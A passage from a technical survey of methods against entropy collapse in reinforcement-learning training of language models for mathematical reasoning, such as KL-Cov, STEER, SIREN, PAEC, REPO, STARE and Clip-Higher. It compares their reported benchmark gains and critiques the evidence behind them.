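| 32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| 32B, Clip-Higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
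| 32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| 32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The gains over GRPO are about 2 to 3 points for the smaller model and 5 to 6 for the larger. KL-Cov raised the 32B model's AIME scores by about 15 points in both years, though Clip-Higher achieved nearly the same on the 2024 problems. Once entropy had levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. Clip-Higher also raised entropy and accuracy at first, but its runs later became unstable and lost accuracy.

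Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because pretraining had given it more to explore. That fits the view that entropy was the bottleneck, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Both methods change only a few lines of the loss function, and verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for an open-source training library, includes scripts for running them.

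### Reweighting by estimated entropy change

Because the covariance score is a poor guide to a single token's effect on entropy, Hao and colleagues built their method, STEER, on their own estimate. It adjusts every token instead of a few outliers. For a token with current probability $\pi$, at a position with entropy $H$, the estimated entropy change is proportional to

$$\Omega\propto-\frac{A}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\pi(1-\pi)(\log\pi+H)$$

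and is zero if clipping already excludes the token. STEER then multiplies the token's contribution to the loss by

$$\lambda=\exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{|\Omega|}{\max|\Omega|}\right)$$

where the maximum is over the batch. Hao and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that the smallest possible weight is 0.7. A token with almost no effect on entropy keeps a weight near 1, and the token with the largest effect loses 30% of its weight.

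Because the formula uses the absolute value of $\Omega$, STEER restrains large increases in entropy as well as large decreases. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, rewarding the rarest token raises entropy, and the change is about ten times as large as when the most common token is rewarded. If the rarest token has the largest effect in the batch, its weight is 0.70 and the most common token's is 0.97. Hao and colleagues justify restraining increases by noting that very high entropy can also harm training.

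On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STEER averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for GRPO. It also led GRPO by 2.3 points on a 14-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, its lead ranged from 0.5 points on a 3-billion-parameter model to 2.5 on a 14-billion-parameter one. The main results average two training runs. Hao and colleagues chose the saved model with the highest accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the six test sets, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

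Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, aim to balance the increases and decreases exactly. Their method, OPEFO, makes only one update per batch, so training stays strictly on-policy. It uses a similar formula to estimate each token's effect on entropy and adds up the increases, $U$, and the decreases, $D$. It then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, where

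$$\lambda=\frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

If the increases total 4 and the decreases total 6, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and both totals become 4.8, so the estimated net change in entropy is zero.

Both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem collection and tested it on the same six benchmarks, but their results for the older methods differ considerably:

| Method | Average, Hao and colleagues | Average, Xu and colleagues |
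|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Strictly on-policy GRPO | – | 50.1 |
| Clip-Higher | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.7 | 50.7 |
| KL-Cov | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| STEER | 48.6 | – |
| OPEFO | – | 52.4 |

KL-Cov beat GRPO by 0.2 points in one set of experiments and by 5.0 in the other, so the benefit of a remedy depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, OPEFO scored 6.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO, with 4.6 points coming from strictly on-policy training and only 2.3 from balancing entropy. On a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the two contributed 5.3 and 1.8 points. A test of simplified versions of OPEFO gives even weaker evidence for balancing. Its row for strictly on-policy GRPO has exactly the same scores as ordinary GRPO in the main results, which makes the simplified versions look 4 to 5 points better than their baseline. In the main results,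 strictly on-policy GRPO averaged 50.1. A simplified version with a fixed $\lambda$ scored slightly lower than that, at 49.8, and two versions that adjusted only one side scored 50.3 and 50.8.

The fixed $\lambda$ was 0.001, the average value over OPEFO's training. This changes a token's weight by only 0.1%, so a gain of more than two points from adjusting $\lambda$ from batch to batch is surprising. Xu and colleagues also selected each method's saved model by its average test score. Repeated runs would be needed to rule out chance.

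### Does the law describe a cause?

We would expect a close fit between entropy and accuracy even if neither affected the other, because both change steadily during training. Suppose a model starts with 0.4 nats of entropy and 20% accuracy, and will end with no entropy and 40% accuracy. Suppose also that the remaining entropy and the remaining accuracy gap both halve every 100 steps, for unrelated reasons. Accuracy is then 30% at 0.2 nats and 35% at 0.1 nats. A curve of the form $-ae^H+b$ drawn through the two endpoints stays within one percentage point of every value in between. It also gives the correct ceiling, even though entropy does not affect accuracy in this example.

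Accurate forecasts from entropy do not prove that running out of it caps performance either, because other variables that change steadily can also produce accurate forecasts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used computing time alone to predict the share of held-out problems a model would solve. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the extended curve closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

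The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues estimated also varied with the training method. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the loss function also raised it. In another comparison, two batch sizes gave almost the same entropy curve but clearly different performance. Cui and colleagues' law doesn't cover these runs, because it applies to training without measures to control entropy and the basic recipe here already used Clip-Higher. The runs still show that entropy alone does not determine where a model stops improving.

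The two versions of GRPO that Xu and colleagues ran are a more direct test because neither includes entropy control. In both, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. If the model and the data fixed the ceiling, the two should have reached similar accuracy, but the strictly on-policy version scored 4.6 points higher. The two runs also used different learning rates, so the staleness of the samples may not fully explain the gap. Whichever difference was responsible raised accuracy without preserving entropy.

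The direction of the relationship also varies across benchmarks and training runs. In a run that follows the law, accuracy should rise whenever entropy falls, giving a rank correlation of −1. Jin and colleagues trained on mathematics alone and found a correlation of −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, but +0.42 on AIME 2024 and +0.63 on an instruction-following test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that, with random rewards, accuracy and entropy fell together in some runs and rose together in others.

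In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to averaging runs, which can make a weak pattern look strong. The objection applies to the 73% and 76% figures, which are averages over 11 models. It applies less to the law, which Cui and colleagues fitted to each model separately.

Jia and colleagues also changed entropy deliberately. They trained Qwen3-8B three times, for 1,000 steps each. One run used ordinary GRPO throughout. The other two rewarded entropy for the first 500 steps, one through the loss and one through the reward, and then returned to ordinary GRPO. Both interventions raised entropy, but neither led to higher final accuracy.

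Defenders of the entropy view can reasonably reply that the model follows the law again once the intervention stops, so it should use up its extra entropy and reach the same ceiling. The experiment shows that a temporary increase in entropy is not enough to raise the ceiling, but it cannot show what would happen if entropy stayed high. Jia and colleagues accept that entropy may play a causal role in other interventions.

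Their proposed remedy is harder to reconcile with the law. Under reward budgeting, the right answers in a group share a fixed total reward, so each gets less when the model succeeds often. In a group of eight, a single right answer has an advantage of 0.88, while seven right answers have an advantage of only 0.02 each. Adding this rule to six existing methods raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 3.2 to 6.7 points, while entropy was mostly lower than without it. Each result comes from a single training run, and the AIME scores come from only eight attempts at each of 30 problems. But scores improved with all six methods, and on a second model too, so preserving entropy does not seem necessary for a higher plateau.

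### The reply from interventions

Several experiments raised entropy on purpose and accuracy rose with it, which is the best evidence that the link is more than a correlation. This happened in the original tests of Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, STEER and OPEFO. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy before training and added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below that level. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and stayed around its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus, which had levelled off early.

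This result supports the claim that entropy collapse can hold a model back. It also counts against the idea that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy, since this one became more accurate without a lasting loss of entropy. The defensible claim is therefore narrower than the law. It is that ordinary GRPO can stop short of what the same model could learn from the same data, and that entropy collapse may be one reason.

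Even this version needs evidence that entropy itself is responsible, because every intervention also changes other things. Clip-Cov changes which mistakes the model learns from, and STEER reduces the largest updates. If gains depended on the amount of entropy, methods that preserve similar amounts should bring similar gains. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level their interventions produced and the model's accuracy. In the same experiments, a suitably tuned entropy bonus kept entropy steady but did not improve on the other runs, and a KL penalty kept it steady but lowered accuracy. Later comparisons by Jia and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues also gave mixed results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. In one of them, a Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH-500 late in training.

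## Adding an entropy bonus to the objective

The most direct way to preserve entropy is to reward the model for it. Researchers used entropy bonuses in robotics and games long before RLVR, where they have worked poorly. A bonus that is too small changes little, and one that is slightly too large can make the model write nonsense. Newer methods limit the bonus to certain tokens, move it into the advantage, or adjust its strength during training.

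### The idea from control tasks and games

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a coefficient $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

$$J_{\text{max-ent}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(R_t+\alpha H_t\big)\Big]$$

A policy trained this way loses part of its reward whenever it becomes certain, so it stops trying an alternative only when the gain is large enough. This can keep a simulated robot from settling on the first clumsy gait that moves it forward. The bonus works well in these tasks partly because they have few actions and a random one seldom does lasting harm. An Atari game has at most 18 joystick actions, and Schulman and colleagues used an entropy coefficient of 0.01 when they tested PPO on Atari games.

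For language models, the usual version adds the average entropy of each sampled answer to the training objective $J$:

$$J_{\text{bonus}}=J+\alpha\,\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}H_t$$

An entropy bonus added to the objective only flattens the probabilities at the positions the model has already reached. If entropy were part of the reward instead, training would also reward tokens for leading to uncertain positions later in the answer.

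### A narrow range of coefficients

Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients. The two smallest, 0.0001 and 0.001, had little effect on entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy.

The safe range also differs between training recipes. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a coefficient of 0.005 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and entropy exploded by step 40. The recipe already included Clip-Higher, which tends to raise entropy, and made 16 updates from each batch. Either could explain why a coefficient that was stable for Cui and colleagues was too large here.

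Jiang and colleagues found that the failed model's probabilities for the first token of an answer were nearly uniform across the vocabulary. Its answers were mostly meaningless strings of tokens, with high entropy at almost every position. The original model had high entropy at only a few positions, often at words such as "To" and "Then" that begin a step of reasoning. In this case, rising entropy was a sign that the run was failing, since the model was no longer exploring different ways to solve the problem.

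Smaller coefficients avoid the explosion but bring little benefit. Jiang and colleagues also tested 0.001, and *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 0.0008. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on a general-purpose model. The table gives the average accuracy of single answers across each team's four or five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Experiment | Without bonus | With bonus |
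|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Jiang and colleagues | 44.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Jiang and colleagues | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jiang and colleagues | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yang and colleagues | 30.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Yang and colleagues | 60.4 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yang and colleagues | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cheng and colleagues | 33.4 | 34.3 |

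Accuracy rose in three comparisons and fell in four, never by more than 1.1 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In Cheng and colleagues' run, entropy spiked after step 1,500, so a coefficient that looks safe early in training may not stay safe.

### Why a uniform bonus fails

One problem is the size of the vocabulary. At most positions only a few tokens make sense, but the formula for entropy treats all tokens alike. Suppose a model is certain of its next token. Moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative raises entropy by 0.056 nats. Spreading the same 1% evenly over 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense, raises it by 0.175 nats, so the bonus for this useless change is about three times as large.

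A simple calculation shows when nonsense wins. Suppose that one token at a position is right and the other $N$ are equally bad, each lowering the expected advantage by $\Delta$. The probabilities that maximise the advantage plus the bonus give the right token

$$p=\frac{1}{1+N e^{-\Delta/\alpha}}$$

This is below one half whenever $\Delta$ is less than $\alpha\ln N$. With a coefficient of 0.01, that threshold is 0.028 for 18 actions and 0.12 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. A stray token can easily reduce the expected reward by less than this threshold, because the model may recover and still reach the right answer. In that case, the best policy under the combined objective would write a stray token more than half the time.

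Long answers make the problem worse. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, only 5% of 3,000-token answers contain no nonsense. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that an odd token creates an unfamiliar context, which makes the model less certain about what follows and further odd tokens more likely. Their comparison of the model before and after the explosion is consistent with this feedback, but does not separate it from the bonus's direct effect at each position.

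An entropy bonus can also take a lot of memory. Petrenko and colleagues point out that computing it exactly requires the logits of the entire vocabulary at every position. For a single answer of 3,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 450 million numbers, or 1.8 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Ordinary policy-gradient training needs only the probabilities of the 3,000 tokens that the model wrote, which memory-efficient software can compute without storing all the logits at once.

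### Choosing where the bonus applies

If most of the vocabulary is nonsense and most positions offer no real choice, an obvious repair is to leave both out of the bonus. Jiang and colleagues do this in a method called SIREN:

1. At each position, keep the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share $p$. Rescale their probabilities to sum to one and compute their entropy.
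2. In each answer, keep only the positions where this entropy is highest.
3. Average the entropy over those positions to get $\bar H$, and penalise its squared distance from the value $H_0$ measured at the start of training.

Filtering tokens can change the entropy considerably. Suppose two sensible tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and 1,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.1. The full entropy is 1.59 nats. If $p$ is 0.85, only the two sensible tokens remain, and their entropy is 0.64 nats. The nonsense tokens no longer affect the entropy, so the method does not raise their logits.

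The last step replaces the fixed bonus with a target:

$$J_{\text{SIREN}}=J-\alpha\,(\bar H-H_0)^2$$

SIREN's entropy term has the same gradient as a bonus on $\bar H$ with coefficient $2\alpha(H_0-\bar H)$, where $H_0$ is the starting entropy. SIREN sets $\alpha$ to 0.005, so the effective coefficient is 0.005 when entropy is half a nat below its starting value and 0.001 when it is a tenth of a nat below. If entropy rises above its starting value, the coefficient becomes negative and pushes entropy back down.

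Jiang and colleagues tested SIREN on five mathematics benchmarks. They report average accuracy and the accuracy of a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer from 8 or 32 attempts. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including versions of SIREN with parts removed:

| Method | Majority vote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Plain bonus | 49.2 | 44.5 |
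| KL-Cov | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| SIREN without the token filter | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| SIREN without the position filter | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| SIREN without the target | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Target only | 52.3 | 43.6 |

The target matters most for stability. With filtering alone, entropy climbed too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001. One reason may be that SIREN averages entropy over only the selected positions, which pushes each of them harder than a plain bonus with the same coefficient would. However, only the full method improved average accuracy over Dr. GRPO; the target alone did not.

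The evidence for the gain in majority voting is limited. SIREN's average was 5.8 points higher than Dr. GRPO's, but 4.7 of those points came from solving four more problems on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025. Jiang and colleagues also chose the saved model with the highest accuracy on the same test sets, and they do not report repeated training runs. SIREN also led on the two other models they tried, but its advantage over Dr. GRPO in average accuracy was only 0.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 1.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

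PAEC, Yang and colleagues' method, gives positions gradual weights instead of strictly including or excluding them. It applies the same kind of token filter, with $p=0.85$, then scores each position on how close the entropy of the remaining tokens is to its maximum and how close the two most likely tokens are to a tie. Positions that score well compared with the rest of the answer get weights near 1, and the others get weights near 0. The training code treats the weights as constants because training could otherwise raise the weighted average by shifting weight onto positions that were already uncertain, without making the model explore more.

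PAEC combines a small constant bonus with a penalty for falling below a lower bound:

$$J_{\text{PAEC}}=J+\alpha\bar H-\lambda\big[\max(0,\ \rho H_0-\bar H)\big]^2$$

Here $\bar H$ is the weighted average entropy, $H_0$ is its average over the first four training steps, and $\rho$ is a fraction below 1. Suppose $H_0$ is 1 nat and $\rho$ is 0.8, so the lower bound is 0.8 nats. When $\bar H$ is 0.9 nats, the penalty is zero and only the constant bonus, whose coefficient is 0.0008, applies. When $\bar H$ is 0.6 nats, the penalty adds $2\lambda\times0.2$ to the effective coefficient. With $\lambda=0.004$, as in the experiments, the effective coefficient triples to 0.0024. Unlike SIREN's target, the penalty never pushes entropy down.

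On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Yang and colleagues compared PAEC with several alternatives, including Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), which adjusts the bonus coefficient during training. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Majority vote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| Plain bonus | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 37.8 | 31.6 |
| AER | 38.7 | 32.4 |
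| PAEC | 41.6 | 32.7 |
| PAEC without the lower bound | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| PAEC without position weights | 38.3 | 32.0 |

PAEC's lead is again much clearer in majority voting than in average accuracy, where it beat AER by only 0.3 points. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it beat GRPO by 3.3 points in majority voting and 1.6 in average accuracy. Yang and colleagues had a sounder way of choosing saved models than the SIREN experiments did, because they used AIME 2023, which was not one of the test sets. They fixed one random seed for the evaluation but report no repeated training runs. The results also contain small errors, since two baselines have majority-vote scores of 9.5% and 9.8% on AIME 2026, which are impossible on a test with 30 problems.

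These repairs still need tuning. PAEC normally sets the threshold for a high weight at the 80th percentile of the scores in an answer. When Yang and colleagues lowered it to the 30th, the majority-vote average fell from 41.6 to 36.6, slightly below the plain bonus's score. Leaving out the score for near-ties reduced the average to 38.0. They made these comparisons on the test benchmarks, so the best setting may partly fit those problems.

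### Using entropy to shape the advantage

Cheng and colleagues leave the objective alone and add an entropy term to each token's advantage:

$$A_t^{\text{shaped}}=A_t+\min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

The training code treats $H_t$ as a constant, so no gradient passes through it and the term does not directly increase entropy. With $\kappa$ set to 2, the added term is at most half the size of the advantage, so it cannot turn a penalty into a reward.

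In the earlier example about the divisors of 360, right answers had an advantage of 1.29 and wrong answers had −0.77. With $\alpha=0.4$, the value used for GRPO, a token at a position with 1 nat of entropy gets an advantage of 1.69 in a right answer and −0.385 in a wrong one. At a position with 0.05 nats, the advantages are almost unchanged at 1.31 and −0.75. The method therefore reinforces uncertain choices more in right answers and penalizes them less in wrong ones.

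However, much of this effect should cancel out, because the added term is the same whichever token the model samples at that position, unless the limit applies. In on-policy training, such a term adds nothing to the gradient on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from the reward introduces no bias. Any systematic effect must come from positions where the limit applies or from updates on reused samples. The term can also add noise, since each batch contains only a few of the tokens the model could have sampled.

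When Cheng and colleagues added the term to GRPO, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 33.4% to 35.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.3% to 51.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote longer answers and checked its work more often, but entropy ended lower with the term than without it, at 0.17 nats compared with 0.34 after 2,000 steps. This result therefore does not support the claim that preserving entropy raises accuracy. Jiang and colleagues tested the method in their own recipe, where it averaged 43.5%, slightly below Dr. GRPO's 44.2%.

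### Steering towards a target

A fixed coefficient cannot adapt when entropy starts to collapse or explode. The bonus that worked for Jin and colleagues applied only when entropy was below its starting level. AER goes further and adjusts the coefficient according to task difficulty and current entropy, with a target based on the initial entropy. Yang and colleagues note that the developers of the open model Skywork Open Reasoner 1 used a similar idea.

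Petrenko and colleagues combine a target with a change to the advantage. Their method, REPO, gives extra credit to unlikely tokens:

$$A_{\text{REPO}}(a)=A(a)-\beta L(a)$$

As before, $L(a)$ is the token's log-probability minus the average, so it is negative for unlikely tokens. With token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and $\beta=0.1$, the three advantages change by −0.045, +0.081 and +0.150. Unlike the term that Cheng and colleagues add, this one depends on which token the model chose, so it does not cancel out. On average, it has the same gradient as an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in entropy becomes

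$$\Delta H_{\text{REPO}}\approx\Delta H+\beta\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta H\|^2$$

The last term is never negative when $\beta$ is positive, so to a first approximation REPO always raises entropy relative to the ordinary update. It also avoids the extra memory that a standard bonus needs, because Petrenko and colleagues estimate it from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens alone.

The method has two versions. REPO-D makes $\beta$ larger at positions where the ordinary update would lower entropy more. REPO-R, which the main experiments use, sets $\beta=\zeta|A|$, so the adjustment is proportional to the size of the advantage. At $\zeta=0.05$, the advantage of a token with probability 0.1 in the same example would rise from 1.29 to 1.39 in a right answer and from −0.77 to −0.71 in a wrong one.

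A controller sets $\zeta$ during training:

1. Measure the entropy of the first batch of answers and use it as the target. Start with $\zeta=0.001$.
2. After each later batch, double $\zeta$ if entropy is below the target and halve it if entropy is above.
3. If $\zeta$ becomes smaller than a minimum size, reverse its sign so that it pushes entropy the other way.
4. Keep its size within fixed limits, which are 0.0001 and 0.05 for REPO-R.

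Suppose the target is 0.30 nats. In the next iteration entropy is 0.27, so $\zeta$ doubles to 0.002. One iteration later entropy is 0.24, so $\zeta$ doubles again to 0.004. The stronger push then raises entropy to 0.31, and $\zeta$ halves to 0.002. The controller can respond quickly, since six doublings take $\zeta$ from its starting value to the upper limit. The published steps are unclear about negative $\zeta$, which the controller would have to double when entropy is too high, because halving it would weaken the downward push. In Petrenko and colleagues' tests, REPO-R scored higher than GRPO.

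*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler switch. When the average entropy of a batch is below 0.3 nats, the method multiplies the advantages of the least likely 10% of tokens in correct answers by 1.1. When entropy is above 0.3, training continues as ordinary GRPO. A second version also multiplies the advantages of the least likely 10% of tokens in wrong answers by 0.9, which softens their penalties.

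Luo and colleagues argue that a 10% change to a tenth of the tokens could stop entropy collapse because the updates that raise entropy nearly cancel those that lower it, so a slight change in their balance can reverse the overall direction. They tested this by removing the switch and trying different multipliers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A multiplier of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily, and 2.0 or more made it diverge. With the switch in place, every multiplier from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target. This is good evidence that feedback makes the exact strength of an intervention matter less, though developers still have to choose the target.

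The most useful baseline in these experiments is GRPO-ds, which is GRPO without a KL penalty and with *DAPO*'s filter that removes unanimous groups. Luo and colleagues trained it themselves, whereas they copied many of their other baselines from earlier papers, so differences in training data and settings may affect those comparisons. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for the simpler version of STARE.

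| Starting model | GRPO-ds | STARE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with tool use | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1 | 60.7 |

The gains range from 3.4 to 5.9 points, larger than the gains in average accuracy from SIREN or PAEC. The main results don't include the spread across training seeds, but a consistent improvement on six models is less likely to be due to chance than an improvement on one. Luo and colleagues also tried eight ways of reweighting tokens on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and all eight beat GRPO-ds on both years of AIME. But all eight were compared with the same GRPO-ds scores, so a baseline run that scored low by chance would have made every variant look better.

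Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps. Under GRPO-ds, entropy approached zero within the first 1,000 steps, and accuracy on AIME stopped improving at about the same time. STARE held entropy near 0.3 nats, and accuracy kept rising until the end of the run, which means much of the benefit came after step 1,000.

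## Changing the clipping rule

Entropy bonuses add a term to counteract the update rule's effect on entropy but leave the rule itself unchanged. Several research teams attribute part of the entropy collapse to the rule, particularly its clipping. With the usual settings, clipping limits increases in the probability of unlikely tokens in correct answers but leaves likely tokens free to become more probable. If this lowers entropy, changing one or two numbers in the objective could slow the decline without extra computation.

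### Clip-Higher

The clip limits the relative change in a token's probability, so its effect depends on the starting probability. *DAPO* compares two tokens in correct answers, one with probability 0.01 and the other with 0.9. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the rare token stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 0.012. The common token's upper bound is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip doesn't stop it from rising to 0.999. The upper bound never affects a token that starts above 0.83. In the *DAPO* runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

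Clip-Higher raises $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 and keeps $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2. The rare token's probability can then reach 0.0128 in one round, a small gain, but one that compounds. If the probability rose to its limit in every round, it would take 22 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old bound and 16 under the new one. *DAPO* does not raise $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ because a larger value would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, and the model would stop sampling them.

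Clip-Higher raised entropy in these runs but contributed little to accuracy. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO, adding its techniques one at a time. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. Ignoring answers that ran over the length limit raised the score to 36%, Clip-Higher raised it to 38%, and three further changes raised it to 50%. Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points gained, which is less than one problem out of 30. Adding the techniques in a different order might have changed its contribution.

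The clip also matters only when training reuses samples, as *DAPO* did with 16 updates per batch. In strictly on-policy training, every importance ratio is 1, so Clip-Higher has no effect, as Xu and colleagues point out.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested Clip-Higher on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both base models straight from pretraining and aligned models with further training. On the aligned models, Clip-Higher slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy. On the base models, it barely changed entropy and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers argue that moving the bound changed little because only about 0.3% of tokens were clipped on the base models. But *DAPO* also started from a base model, so the difference cannot depend only on whether a model is aligned. The number and size of the updates between rounds of sampling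 probably matter too.

The best setting also varied between models. Accuracy on the aligned 4B model improved steadily up to $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.32$, the highest value tested, while the 8B model did best at 0.28. Liu and colleagues describe the trend on the smaller model as a possible "scaling law", but two model sizes are too few to show how the best value changes with size.

Their most useful evidence for the *DAPO* argument is which words the clip affects. At 0.2, the clip often stopped updates to connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can turn the reasoning in a new direction. At 0.28, it affected far fewer tokens, mostly common words such as "is" and "the".

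### Why the two bounds have opposite effects

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) found that clipping at the lower bound raises entropy, that clipping at the upper bound lowers it, and that the upper bound has the stronger effect at the usual settings. Clip-Higher preserves entropy because it makes clipping at the upper bound less frequent.

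To separate the effect of the clip from that of the reward, they considered training on random rewards:

1. Score every answer by a coin flip. Advantages are then positive and negative equally often, whatever the answer contains. Without clipping, the expected first-order change in entropy is zero.
2. Make one update. Some tokens become more likely and others less likely.
3. At the next update, the clip removes rewards for tokens that have risen above the upper bound, but keeps penalties for them. It removes penalties for tokens that have fallen below the lower bound, but keeps rewards for them.
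4. At most positions, one token has nearly all the probability. A token at 0.95 can rise by only about 5%, so the tokens that cross the bounds are nearly always unlikely ones.
5. Above the upper bound, unlikely tokens now receive only penalties. Probability flows back to the dominant token and entropy falls. Below the lower bound, unlikely tokens receive only rewards, so entropy rises.

For the natural policy gradient, the expected change at one position is

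$$\Delta H\propto p_{\text{low}}\big(\bar I_{\text{low}}-H\big)-p_{\text{high}}\big(\bar I_{\text{high}}-H\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the total probability of the tokens below the lower bound, and $\bar I_{\text{low}}$ is their average value of $-\log\pi$. The other two symbols are the same quantities for tokens above the upper bound. Both brackets are positive when the clipped tokens are unlikely enough.

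The formula suggests one reason the upper bound has more influence. Suppose two tokens start with probability 0.01 each, and one rises just past 0.012 while the other falls just below 0.008. A third token has the remaining 0.98, and entropy is 0.11 nats. The lower-bound term is then about 0.038 and the upper-bound term is about 0.052, so entropy falls. The upper-bound term is larger because the model is now more likely to choose the token that rose.

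The proof applies only where one token dominates, which for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens means a probability of at least about 0.987. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Park and colleagues found a token with probability 0.99 or more at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps. Most positions therefore qualify, but they are the ones with the least entropy, and the proof does not cover positions where several tokens are plausible. It also assumes a tabular policy and a single earlier update. Given these limits, the experiments matter more than the proof.

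In those experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost entropy when trained on random rewards with both $\varepsilon$ values at 0.2. Tightening the lower clip or loosening the upper one raised entropy, as predicted. Adding a weak KL penalty to these runs did not reverse the effects. Small Llama and OLMo models also lost entropy under symmetric clipping. Park and colleagues suggest that this loss of entropy may help explain why some Qwen models improve on benchmarks after training on random rewards.

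They also trained a model with randomly initialised weights, where no token dominates. Its entropy changed by only about 0.00005 nats over the whole run. This supports the theory only weakly, because entropy in such a model is already near its maximum and small updates hardly change it.

Park and colleagues ran a better test, using real rewards and the optimiser that developers normally use. They made one update to Qwen2.5-3B and copied the model and optimiser four times. They then made the same second update to each copy, with no clipping, only the lower clip, only the upper clip, or both. The lower clip raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper clip lowered it by about 0.0015. With both, entropy ended 0.0009 nats lower than with neither. That difference is small, but it would add up to almost a tenth of a nat over 100 updates if it stayed constant. Because the four copies differed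 only in the clip, this is direct evidence that standard clipping lowers entropy.

### Accuracy and coverage with real rewards

Clipping explains only part of the entropy collapse. Removing the upper clip made entropy rise when rewards were random but only slowed its fall when they were real, so rewarding correct answers lowers entropy by itself.

Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on real mathematics problems, removing each clip in turn. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with standard deviations across three training runs.

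| Clipping | pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
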